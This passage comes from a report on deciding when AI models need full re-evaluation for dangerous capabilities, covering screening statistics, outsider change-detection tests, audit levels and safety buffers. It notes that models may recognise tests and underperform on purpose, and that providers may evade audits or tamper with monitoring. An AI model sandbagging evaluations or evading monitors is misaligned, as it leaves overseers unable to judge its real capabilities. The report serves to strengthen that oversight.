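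Some updates need no grading. If two versions choose the same answer on 97% of multiple-choice questions, their scores can't differ by more than 3 points, whichever answers are correct. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) used this fact to clear 56% of harmless updates without any human grading. For updates that did need it, grading only the disagreements took a median of 327 grades, compared with 2,906 for grading answers at random. Balachandran was looking for updates that made a model worse, but the same arithmetic applies to gains. It doesn't cover open-ended answers, where two responses can differ in wording and still be equally good.

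### Repeating the test every week

A 5% chance of a false alarm sounds low, but it applies to every test. If the company runs 26 independent weekly tests on a model that hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^26 ≈ 74%

It would get an average of 1.3 false alarms in those six months. Staff who have investigated several may stop taking the screen seriously.

Real weekly tests may not be independent. If the company measured the baseline only once and the old version scored low by chance, every later version will look better than it should, and the alarms will come in runs. The company can reduce this by measuring the baseline several times.

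One remedy is to make each test stricter. The company can keep the chance of any false alarm in 26 tests below 5% by limiting the chance in each test to 0.19%, which is 5% divided by 26. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in a single week would then take about 1,300 paired tasks instead of 580.

A cumulative-sum chart uses the data better, because it adds up evidence from week to week. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. In the notation of *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), slightly simplified, the running total S after week t is

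S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the week's score, μ is the baseline average, and k is an allowance for noise. The total grows when the score is above μ + k and shrinks when it is below, but never drops below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level.

Suppose the company's model averages 5 out of 20 break-ins, the allowance is 1 and the alarm level is 8. Each week the company adds to a running total the amount by which the score exceeds 6. If the model then scores 7, 6, 8, 7, 8 and 8, the total goes 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, and the chart raises an alarm in the sixth week. A weekly test at the 5% level would not flag any of these scores, because it would need a 9.

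The table compares the chart with two simpler rules. It assumes that the company knows the baseline average and that the model has the same chance of solving each break-in, regardless of whether it solved the others.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a rise from 5 to 7 | Average time to notice a rise from 5 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at any score of 9 or more | 24 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week |
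| Alarm at any score of 11 or more | 5 years | 19 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Cumulative-sum chart | 5 years | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |

For the same rate of false alarms, the chart detects a small, lasting gain in less than half the time a strict weekly cutoff takes. The chart still takes twice as long as the loose cutoff. During those eight weeks people are using a model that has already improved, so the safety buffer has to cover the delay.

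Raising the alarm level makes false alarms much rarer while adding relatively little delay. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves that, in the standard version of the chart, the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the level. The delay grows at most in proportion to the level. Moving the company's alarm from 8 to 10 would stretch the time between false alarms from 5 years to roughly 13, and add about two weeks to the time it takes to notice a rise from 5 to 7. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) points out that any rate of false alarms has a minimum delay that no detector can beat.

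Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should routinely monitor deployed models this way, as factories monitor a production line. An alarm could lead to a human review or suspending one feature. For capability, a chart is most useful when small gains accumulate over many edits, since larger changes get their own screening tests.

Sequential tests offer a stronger guarantee against false alarms. In the version Zhou and colleagues use, the company starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Each new result makes the stake grow or shrink. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks. A basic test repeated weekly has no such limit, and even a cumulative-sum chart will eventually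 give a false alarm.

This guarantee also slows detection, because the stake can shrink during months without a change and then has to recover. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) avoids this by starting a new sequence at every step. In Balachandran's experiments, the test needed a median of 964 inputs to raise an alarm about an update that had made a model worse. A chatbot with thousands of users can collect that many inputs quickly, but a company that runs its 20 break-ins once a week would need almost a year.

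A company that releases many updates also has to limit false alarms across all of them. Balachandran's method divides one error budget across the whole sequence. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest controlling the share of alarms that are false, which is probably enough for a screening test.

### The Joint Research Centre's two approaches

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned a study of the closely related problem of deciding whether a modified general-purpose model's behaviour has changed enough for EU law to treat it as a new model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to decide this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They set no numerical thresholds, which they consider a policy choice, and report no experiments of their own.

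They prefer to measure the change directly. Testers estimate each version's level in several broad capabilities, then add up the absolute differences to get the distance between versions. If one capability rises by 0.5 and another falls by 0.5, the distance is 1. Small updates that push a capability in the same direction add up, as long as testers keep comparing new versions with the original.

Testers can also compare individual answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a measure called CAPA, which is

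(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. Suppose two versions each get 60% of a set of two-option questions right and agree on 80% of them, so one answer in five has changed although the total score has not. Expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so CAPA is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58. A value of 1 would mean that the versions always agree.

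These measures can give different results. A modified model might answer every easy question as before but solve much harder ones, which would barely affect overall agreement but greatly raise its estimated capability. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour broad capability profiles because the law defines general-purpose models by their range, but they acknowledge that profiles are unsuitable for detecting improvement at only a few specific tasks. A re-evaluation trigger has to detect such improvement, so a developer should compare answers within each dangerous domain. It should also count gains separately from losses, since both of the Centre's measures show the same change whether a model has become better or worse at hacking.

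The other approach uses proxies: the cost of the modification, the compute, the amount and variety of data, and how far the weights moved. These take less work than testing, but choosing sensible limits requires knowing how they relate to behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying this by applying one kind of modification to several models in different amounts, measuring how each model's capabilities change, and checking whether the proxy predicts the change. Each common method would need its own study, because some fine-tuning methods use much less compute than others. The relationship also depends on the aim of the modification, since adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one.

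Pacchiardi and colleagues count fine-tuning and compression as changes to a model, but not better prompts, scaffolds or tools, because these don't change the model itself. A company could still use their direct measures on a whole system. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model.

### How well cheap tests predict expensive ones

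Even a precise screen is useful only if its tasks predict the result of a full assessment. Recent studies show that cheap benchmarks generally predict expensive ones fairly well. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted scores on four benchmarks for AI agents from short questions that need no scaffold. They selected questions and fitted a formula using 13 models, then predicted the score of a 14th. With about 100 questions, the average error was under 4 points, and the method ranked two models correctly about 85% of the time. It cost less than 1% as much as running the agent benchmarks.

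Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar in a larger collection of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. When they used only older models to predict 27 newer ones, each with five known scores, the median error rose to 4.8 points. Their method ranked models correctly 84% of the time, and 92% when the true gap was at least 5 points.

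An error of 4 or 5 points is about as large as the 5-point rise the company wants to detect. These methods can therefore show that a new model's capability differs greatly from the old one's, but not that a modest update has changed little.

The more serious problem is that both studies based their predictions on models that had mostly improved at many things together. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks the models had in common, so the predictions depend mainly on general ability and would probably miss a narrow gain, such as one from fine-tuning on reports of security flaws. Both studies also predicted scores on general benchmarks, not the results of the expert probing and uplift studies in a full assessment.

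Biology provides a more direct comparison, and there benchmarks overstated the risk. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with little laboratory experience in a laboratory for eight weeks. Half could use leading AI models, chosen partly for their strong results on biology benchmarks, and the other half had only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

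Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Someone who saw only that result might have expected a large effect in the laboratory.

AI may have helped people in the laboratory trial. So few of them finished that the trial couldn't rule out AI more than doubling the completion rate. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The trial shows that even an expensive study can have too few successes to detect an important change.

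It is better for a trigger to overstate danger than to understate it, but one comparison doesn't show that cheap tests always overstate it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that benchmarks can also understate what models can do, for example when a refusal or a login check stops an agent that a person could easily have helped.

A company can test how well its screen predicts the results of a full assessment by running the screen on the older models it keeps for measuring elicitation deltas, which have already been fully assessed. It should include some narrowly fine-tuned models. With only a handful of models, the estimate will be rough, but the comparison will at least show whether the screen missed any model that the full assessment flagged.

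### How a real gain can escape the screen

Many tests are already saturated, with the best models scoring near the top. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The rate was 43% for benchmarks under two years old and 55% for those over five, a difference that could be due to chance.

If the company's model already solves 19 of the 20 screening tasks, its score can rise by only one. The company should replace tasks before the score gets that high and run the baseline on the new ones, so that the results can still be compared.

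Tasks that a model almost never solves cause a similar problem. Suppose an update raises the chance of completing a very hard break-in from zero to 3% per attempt. If the company makes 20 attempts, it has a 54% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result can prove for a given number of trials. Across eight safety test suites, Kaur found that current benchmarks are large enough to rule out common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small to rule out rare, catastrophic ones. More attempts help, but giving the model partial credit for completing some of the steps may take fewer resources.

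Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test tasks, or very similar ones, during training. *Open-World Evaluations* points out that a task precise enough to use in a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and that some evaluation platforms are now also training platforms. Contamination usually causes a false alarm, because the new version looks better than it is. It can also hide a real gain if memorised answers have pushed the baseline close to the maximum score.

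The company can check whether a model has memorized test tasks by keeping some tasks private and adding new ones regularly, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt a hacking test for Astra from recently published flaws. If a new version improves on the old tasks but not on equally hard private ones, memorization probably explains the improvement.

The hardest case is a model that recognises the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says models are increasingly likely to identify some tasks as evaluations and to behave differently in them than in similar real work. A screen is especially easy to recognise if the company runs the same 20 tasks every week. A model that held back would produce a flat line on the chart even if its capability had risen, and adding more tasks would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

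The Forum suggests that unexpectedly low scores, which a screen for dangerous gains would normally ignore, may justify more thorough testing because they can come from a broken test or from deliberate underperformance. The company should therefore investigate if a new version fails several break-in tasks that the old one solved reliably, especially if it has improved at ordinary programming. This check won't catch a model that holds back just enough to match its old score. To look for one, the company could compare the model's test results with how well it does similar work for real users, whose tasks differ from the 20 in the test.

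## Detecting a change from outside the developer

A developer can keep an old version of its model and run it beside the new one. Customers, auditors and regulators usually see only an interface, and may never hear about changes to the model behind it. But they can save some of the model's answers and check whether later answers look different.

### Comparing answers with a stored reference

A language model's output is partly random, so one changed answer is weak evidence of a change. An outsider has to send the same prompts many times on different dates and compare how often each answer appears. If the prompt "Name a colour" returned "blue" in 70 of 100 attempts in January and 40 of 100 in March, something behind the interface has almost certainly changed.

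Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a version of this test for longer answers. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, and collected about ten answers per snippet from both a trusted copy of the model and the service under test. They counted the positions where two answers had the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should match as often as answers from the same source. An auditor can estimate how large a gap chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling answers between the two sets and recalculating the gap.

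With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77% of changes such as watermarking and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered through one service) advertised as running Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

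That is cheap for one audit but expensive for constant monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sampling one endpoint every hour this way would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The paper's own method costs $0.14. It sends a prompt that can be as short as the letter "x" and reads the log probabilities that some services return with the text, which show how likely the model considered each possible next token. If the probability of "blue" falls from 52% to 50%, an outsider would need thousands of text answers to notice, but a few log probabilities may be enough.

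On small, deliberate changes to open models, this method ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test and 50% for guessing. Its main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) came close to this accuracy using only the output text. They look for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely. When the service is set to always choose the most likely token, numerical noise determines which of the two it picks, so each appears in roughly half the answers. Even a slight change to the model tends to make one token clearly more likely, and that token then appears every time.

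The test uses five such prompts and asks for three answers to each. If the ties are exact and nothing has changed, the three answers to a given prompt will agree a quarter of the time, and the answers will agree on all five prompts in one test out of 1,024 on average. Running the test hourly costs about $2.20 a year. It ranks changed models above unchanged ones 90% of the time, or 87% when the change is a single step of fine-tuning.

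Those accuracy figures come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Results from live services are harder to interpret because outsiders rarely learn whether a model changed. The log-probability test found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, but no provider confirmed any of them. The near-tie test found eight suspected changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice that the host had replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with a different 14-billion-parameter one. The others could be real changes or false alarms.

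### Checking for a substituted model

A reseller may also charge for an expensive model and secretly serve a cheap one, in which case an evaluation through that reseller would test the wrong model.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for a change by asking about obscure numerical facts. For example, a model might always give the same wrong height for a little-known mountain, while other models give different wrong heights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each, because models differ in which answers they pick most often, even when told to choose at random.

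| | Fang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16 | 16 |
| Accuracy | Caught all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 checks | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for the four models studied most closely |
| Cost of one audit | About $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra | $0.003 to $0.048 for those four models |
| Effect of harmless changes in settings | No false alarms in 30 checks | Frequent false alarms for some models |

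Fang and colleagues also audited 28 real reseller endpoints and found seven that didn't match the model they advertised. Resellers can make a substitution harder to spot by switching models for only some requests, but in simulations the test still caught 95% of cases in which 15% of requests went to a different model.

Both tests need a trusted reference, which is usually the developer's own service. This works against a dishonest reseller, but if the developer updates its own model, the reference changes too. An outsider must then compare the model's answers with ones saved earlier, and a test designed to ignore small differences may miss a fine-tune. Saved answers also start only when the outsider began collecting them, so they can't show whether the model on sale at launch was the one the developer had tested for dangerous capabilities.

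### Output, weights and danger

Even a perfect output test would show an outsider only whether the output had changed, not whether the weights had changed or the model had become more dangerous.

Suppose that in June the hypothetical company moves its January model to new processors and runs it at lower precision to save money. Computers round as they add, so the order and precision of the additions affect the total. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Differences like this can change which of two nearly tied options the model picks, and that can set off a customer's alarm. But the stored weights haven't changed, and the model still solves 25 of the 100 break-ins.

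In July a customer builds a much better scaffold, and the same model solves 45 with it. Anyone who sends the model the usual test prompts gets the same answers as before, because the improvement is in the customer's software. The developer also finishes a stronger model and gives it only to its own researchers. Outsiders can't query that model, so they can't detect it by testing outputs.

| Event | Does the public output change? | Do the public model's weights change? | Does dangerous capability rise? |
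|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Probably | No | No |
| Friendlier system prompt | Probably | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on security flaws | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Customer's better scaffold | No | No | Yes |
| Stronger internal model | No | No | Yes, inside the company |

The size of a change in output is also a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared services on a coding benchmark, the distance between the services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

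Output tests can also miss real changes. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues found that every method they compared had difficulty detecting LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test usually missed 8-bit quantization in smaller models. They also warn that a provider could recognise audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues' questions are harder to recognise because an auditor can keep generating new ones, but a provider could still treat a known auditor's account differently.

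A passed test is weak evidence that nothing has changed, and a failed one is a reason to look further. To find out whether the model has become more dangerous, an outsider has to run a capability test through the interface, where the product's safeguards may block hacking or biology tasks. The developer's terms of service may also prohibit such testing. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine developers and found that six banned benchmarking or restricted competitors in ways that could cover it. They propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest.

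### What version numbers and change notices add

Outsiders would have to infer less if developers disclosed more. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered dated or numbered versions of their models, but many customers use a general name that the developer can switch to a new version at any time. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two developers published a list of which version each general name currently referred to.

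Eight of the nine developers kept public release notes, but only two marked which changes were relevant to safety. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their queries was the one in the published safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had evaluated, but customers still had to trust that this was the version they were using.

Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a checksum. An evaluator can record the checksum and use it later to request the same version, but has to trust Replicate to run the version that matches it.

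Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers with different consequences. A large rise in capability, a marked change in refusals or a new dangerous ability would require a full re-evaluation. A shift in output would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as a tool or system prompt, would require a disclosure within a fixed time. This avoids weeks of testing when output shifts because a server rounds numbers differently. But a new tool could make a model more dangerous and trigger only a disclosure, so whoever receives the disclosure should be able to order a screening test.

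### Checking the model directly

An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can detect changes much better than one who sees only text. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues have the auditor re-run some of a provider's requests with the same random seed, the number that determines the model's "random" choices. If the model is unchanged, more than 98% of the tokens should match. The mismatches come from harmless numerical noise, which the auditor measures beforehand on trusted machines. The method identified 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. If the provider also supplied a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough.

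Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer would have to let the auditor use the weights in a secure environment. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show, without revealing the weights, that a provider had run the right model, but one system Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments more promising. These protected areas of a chip can certify which program and weights they are running, and they slow the model much less than cryptographic proofs do.

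All of these methods check whether the provider is running the agreed model. They don't detect a customer's scaffold or a second model that the company hasn't mentioned.

### What auditors could notice between audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's own statements.

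| Level | Access | What the auditor could notice between audits | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks with several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Only what any customer could | Almost any change behind the interface |
| AAL-2 | Months of deeper access, with sampled logs, staff interviews and limited monitoring | Changes in the systems being monitored | Undisclosed training runs and systems outside the sample |
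| AAL-3 | Several years of access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Major training runs, new internal models and shifts in behaviour | Changes hidden by tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections as well | Deliberately hidden training runs and models | New methods of evasion, or compromised chips |

Suppose the hypothetical company fine-tunes its model on security flaws in March. An AAL-1 auditor who finished in January would have no special way of knowing. An AAL-2 auditor who was monitoring the product might notice a change in its output and ask for the release records. An AAL-3 auditor could see the training run itself, possibly before release, and the company's certification would lapse until someone had reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on how large a change should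 make a certification lapse.

The stronger internal model is harder to detect. An audit can be right about a company's main product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". An AAL-2 auditor might hear about the model in an interview or see it in computing records, but only AAL-3 would make it hard to overlook. Even an AAL-4 audit of the company could miss the customer's scaffold, because the scaffold runs on the customer's computers. The auditor would have to detect it from unusual patterns in the company's usage logs.

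Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if investment began soon. They estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year. A regulator therefore can't yet assume that an outside audit will reveal what changes after the auditors leave.

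### Confidentiality and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Each additional person who can reach the weights could leak them. Auditors may also work for several competing companies, and logs can contain customers' private conversations. Even the cheapest output test involves a similar trade-off because it relies on log probabilities, which researchers have used to recover hidden prompts and parts of a model's design. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers restricted related features after such work.

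Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting a developer's sensitive material by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and by splitting the material among different teams. The auditor's test questions also need protection, because a developer that sees them could train on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system designed to keep both sides' material confidential, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

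These arrangements protect secrets, but the public has to trust the auditor, as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic's research speed had to.

Developers have a much stronger confidentiality argument for withholding weights from outsiders than for withholding version checksums and change notices from a regulator. A checksum reveals nothing useful about how a model works, and a notice that a model has a new tool usually reveals only what competitors could discover by using the product. A regulator could therefore require both from every frontier developer and run cheap output tests to look for unreported changes. Once AAL-3 access is practical, the regulator could reserve it for companies whose internal models are well ahead of their public ones, since output tests can't detect those internal models.

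## Combining triggers, safety buffers and a calendar backstop

Dates, compute counts, event lists and test scores each miss some changes, so a workable rule combines them. Staff run a quick test often, and do a full assessment when its results warrant one or when too much time has passed since the last full assessment.

### Writing the rule in order

Suppose a second company scores its model on a 100-point hacking test. The model scored 60 in its last full assessment, and the company has set the capability threshold at 75. Its re-evaluation rule could have seven parts.

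1. Set the baseline. The company keeps everything it needs to rerun the last fully assessed version. The baseline should be the version on sale. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring a shortcut, in which they assess a nearby training snapshot and use automated metrics to check that the released model hasn't moved far from it. These techniques are not yet reliable.
2. List the events. New weights, scaffolds, tools and permissions each lead to a screening test, and so do larger computing budgets and newly published elicitation methods. An early draft framework from METR recommends two milestones for a model in development: every doubling of effective compute, and the point just before the model starts running significant internal operations. A released model needs a longer list, because a new scaffold for customers involves neither.
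3. Choose the screening test. The company runs it after every listed event and compares the result with the baseline. A rise of 8 points requires a full assessment.
4. Size the safety buffer. A trigger at 68 leaves 7 points before the threshold. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly and how suddenly the model's score can rise.
5. Fix the escalation step and its deadline. At 68, a full assessment starts immediately and has to finish within 28 days. Until then, the company releases no further upgrades. The Forum describes a softer option, in which a developer adds safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and continues testing during a limited release.
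6. Name who decides. The Forum suggests separating the people who run the tests from the person who acts on them, who should have the authority to stop a release and formal responsibility for the remaining risk. The rule should also say what happens if that person doesn't decide in time. The safer default is that the full assessment goes ahead.
7. Set a latest date. The company does another full assessment within 182 days of the last one, whatever the screening tests show. Only a full assessment restarts the clock, or staff could postpone it forever with cheap tests.

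### How four rules handle the same model

After the full assessment, the company improves its product three times.

| Day | Change | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full assessment | | | 60 |
| 40 | Fine-tune | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 75 | Better scaffold | 7 | 11 | 71 |
| 130 | Larger computing budget | 5 | 16 | 76 |

The model crosses the threshold of 75 on day 130. When the company finds out depends on its rule.

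| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Full assessment every six months | The company finds the crossing on day 182, 52 days late |
| Full assessment after a fourfold rise in training compute | The trigger never fires |
| Full assessment after a gain of 8 points over the previous version | The trigger never fires |
| Full assessment after a gain of 8 points over the baseline | The trigger fires on day 75, 55 days before the crossing |

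The compute rule fails because the fine-tune adds perhaps 1% to the training compute, and the other two changes add none. The two 8-point rules use the same test and cutoff, and differ only in what they compare. A company that compares each version with the one before it sees gains of 4, 7 and 5 points, all below the cutoff, so it never orders an assessment, although the model has gained 16 points in total.

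The order of the changes doesn't matter here. Any two of them add at least 9 points, so the baseline rule always fires at the second change, and the model never crosses the threshold before the third.

The company also needs a test with enough tasks to measure the gain accurately. On a 100-task test, if the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, a real gain of 11 points will measure below 8 points about one time in four. With 400 tasks, this happens about one time in ten.

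Suppose the trigger fires on day 75 and the full assessment confirms the score of 71. If the company makes 71 its new baseline and keeps the 8-point rule, the trigger moves up to 79, which is above the threshold. The larger computing budget then takes the model to 76 without triggering another assessment. To prevent this, the company needs to set the trigger at 8 points above the baseline or at 68, whichever is lower. A model at 71 is already above 68, so the company should either put the stronger safeguards in place or do a full assessment before every further upgrade.

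The 55 days of warning are useful mainly for building those safeguards. A company that screens every upgrade before release could have discovered the score of 76 on day 130, before any customer got the larger budget. But it would then have had a finished product with no safeguards ready, and the pressure to dispute a test result is greatest at that point.

### How large the buffer should be

The buffer has to cover everything that could raise the model's real capability before the safeguards are working, plus any error in the test. In its early draft, METR also allows for how inaccurate similar assessments have been, and calls for a wider margin where the possible harm is more severe.

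The simplest way to size a buffer is to multiply the rate of progress by the time the buffer has to last. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, can illustrate the method because it has a long public record. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out two years earlier. At that rate, a buffer that has to last six months should be 7 points.

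But progress comes in steps. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November, 5 points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, that is about four months of progress in one day. Between September 2024 and June 2026, new records beat the previous one by about 2 points on average, though OpenAI's o1 beat o1-mini by 6.

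Epoch AI also calculates a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time. The last column below shows how far the top of that range is above the June 2026 record of 162.5.

| Time after the June record | Rise expected from the trend | Rise to the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 8.7 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 12.9 points |

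Testing every month instead of every six months cuts the expected rise by five-sixths, but it cuts the cautious figure by only about half, because a single release can bring a large jump however often the company tests. Frequent testing can therefore only partly replace a wide buffer.

Fable 5.2 came out five months after the June record and scored 11.5 points higher. The trend implied a rise of about 6 points in that time, and the top of the range was about 11.5. A buffer based on the trend would therefore have been far too small, while one based on the top of the range would have been just large enough. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its scoring method between the two releases, which moved scores by about 1 point on average. Bogaart and colleagues also caution that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. Even the wider buffer leaves about a one in twenty chance that the next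 record will exceed it, which may be too high if the danger is a biological weapon.

The rate of progress can also change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. A buffer designed to last six months at the old rate would have lasted just over three months at the new one. The company should use recent data to recalculate the buffer after each full assessment.

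These figures illustrate the method and shouldn't go into a real rule. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that a general index can hide differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering. Neither the overall score nor the software engineering score measures how well a model breaks into networks.

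The company needs a record of its own hacking scores. In the example, the largest single gain was 7 points, the same size as the buffer. A model that scored 67 wouldn't set off the trigger, and another 7-point gain would take it to 74. If the test understated the model's ability by 2 points, the model would then be over the threshold without the company knowing. Lowering the trigger from 8 points above the baseline to 5 would widen the buffer to 10 points. The trigger would still fire on day 75 in the example, but the company should expect more false alarms.

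### The case for fixed dates

The baseline trigger in the example works because the company made all three changes itself and tested each one. Suppose instead that a customer built the scaffold and paid for the larger computing budget. The company's log would contain only the fine-tune, its screening score would stay at 64, and no trigger would fire. A full assessment scheduled for day 182 could still find the score of 76, because it would run whether or not the company had detected a change.

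This works only if the testers use the best scaffolds and budgets available on day 182, because the set-up from day 0 would give 64 again.

Dates are also easy to check, because an outsider can compare the dates of two assessments without seeing the model, the scores or the change log. Checking a measured-change trigger requires all three. This is a good reason for SaferAI to want a fixed period in every company's policy, and for regulators to like rules such as the EU Code's six-month report. A fixed date also leaves staff less room to argue than a trigger that depends on whether a gain was material.

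A fixed test date also limits the damage from every other mistake in the rule. If a model is equally likely to cross the threshold on any day between two tests six months apart, the company will find out 91 days later on average and 182 days later at worst. If the change-based triggers catch nine out of ten crossings immediately and the scheduled test catches the rest, the average delay falls to about nine days.

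### The case against fixed dates

Full assessments take a lot of expert time. A company that spent four weeks assessing each of its five deployed models twice a year would be testing for 40 weeks of the year. Much of that work would confirm that unchanged models still had the same scores. The same experts might learn more by studying a new model or improving a weak test.

When testing follows fixed dates, staff may also treat it as a routine and rerun the last round's tests to meet the deadline instead of asking what has changed. A company that knows the dates can release a large upgrade the day after an assessment, and nobody has to examine it for six months.

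The most serious objection is that a calendar can give false reassurance. On day 181 of the example, a company that relied only on the calendar could truthfully say that its model had passed its latest assessment and that the next one was on schedule, even though the model would have been over the threshold for 51 days. The company might have watched the model more closely if it had not had a recent pass.

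These objections are strong against a rule that uses only dates but much weaker against a backstop date, since a large upgrade would set off another trigger first. The company can reduce the number of assessments prompted by the deadline alone if it restarts the clock whenever a trigger leads to a full assessment. In the example, an assessment that finished on day 103 would move the deadline from day 182 to day 285. If the company has several models, it could fully assess the most capable one at the deadline and run updated screening tests on the others, provided their safeguards are as strong.

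Some studies are better run on a schedule than in response to a trigger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that realistic attack simulations, such as laboratory uplift studies, take too many resources to run for every model. It suggests running them periodically to assess the risk from AI models in general, then applying the results to representative models.

The Forum also suggests treating an assessment as valid for a limited time, based on how fast elicitation techniques are likely to improve. It is useful to think of the backstop as an expiry date, after which readers should no longer rely on the result. A trigger can bring that date forward.

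### How often auditors recommend checking

Internal auditors, who check a company's controls and report to its board, have debated how often to conduct reviews for much longer than AI evaluators have. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) apply internal audit standards to AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years.

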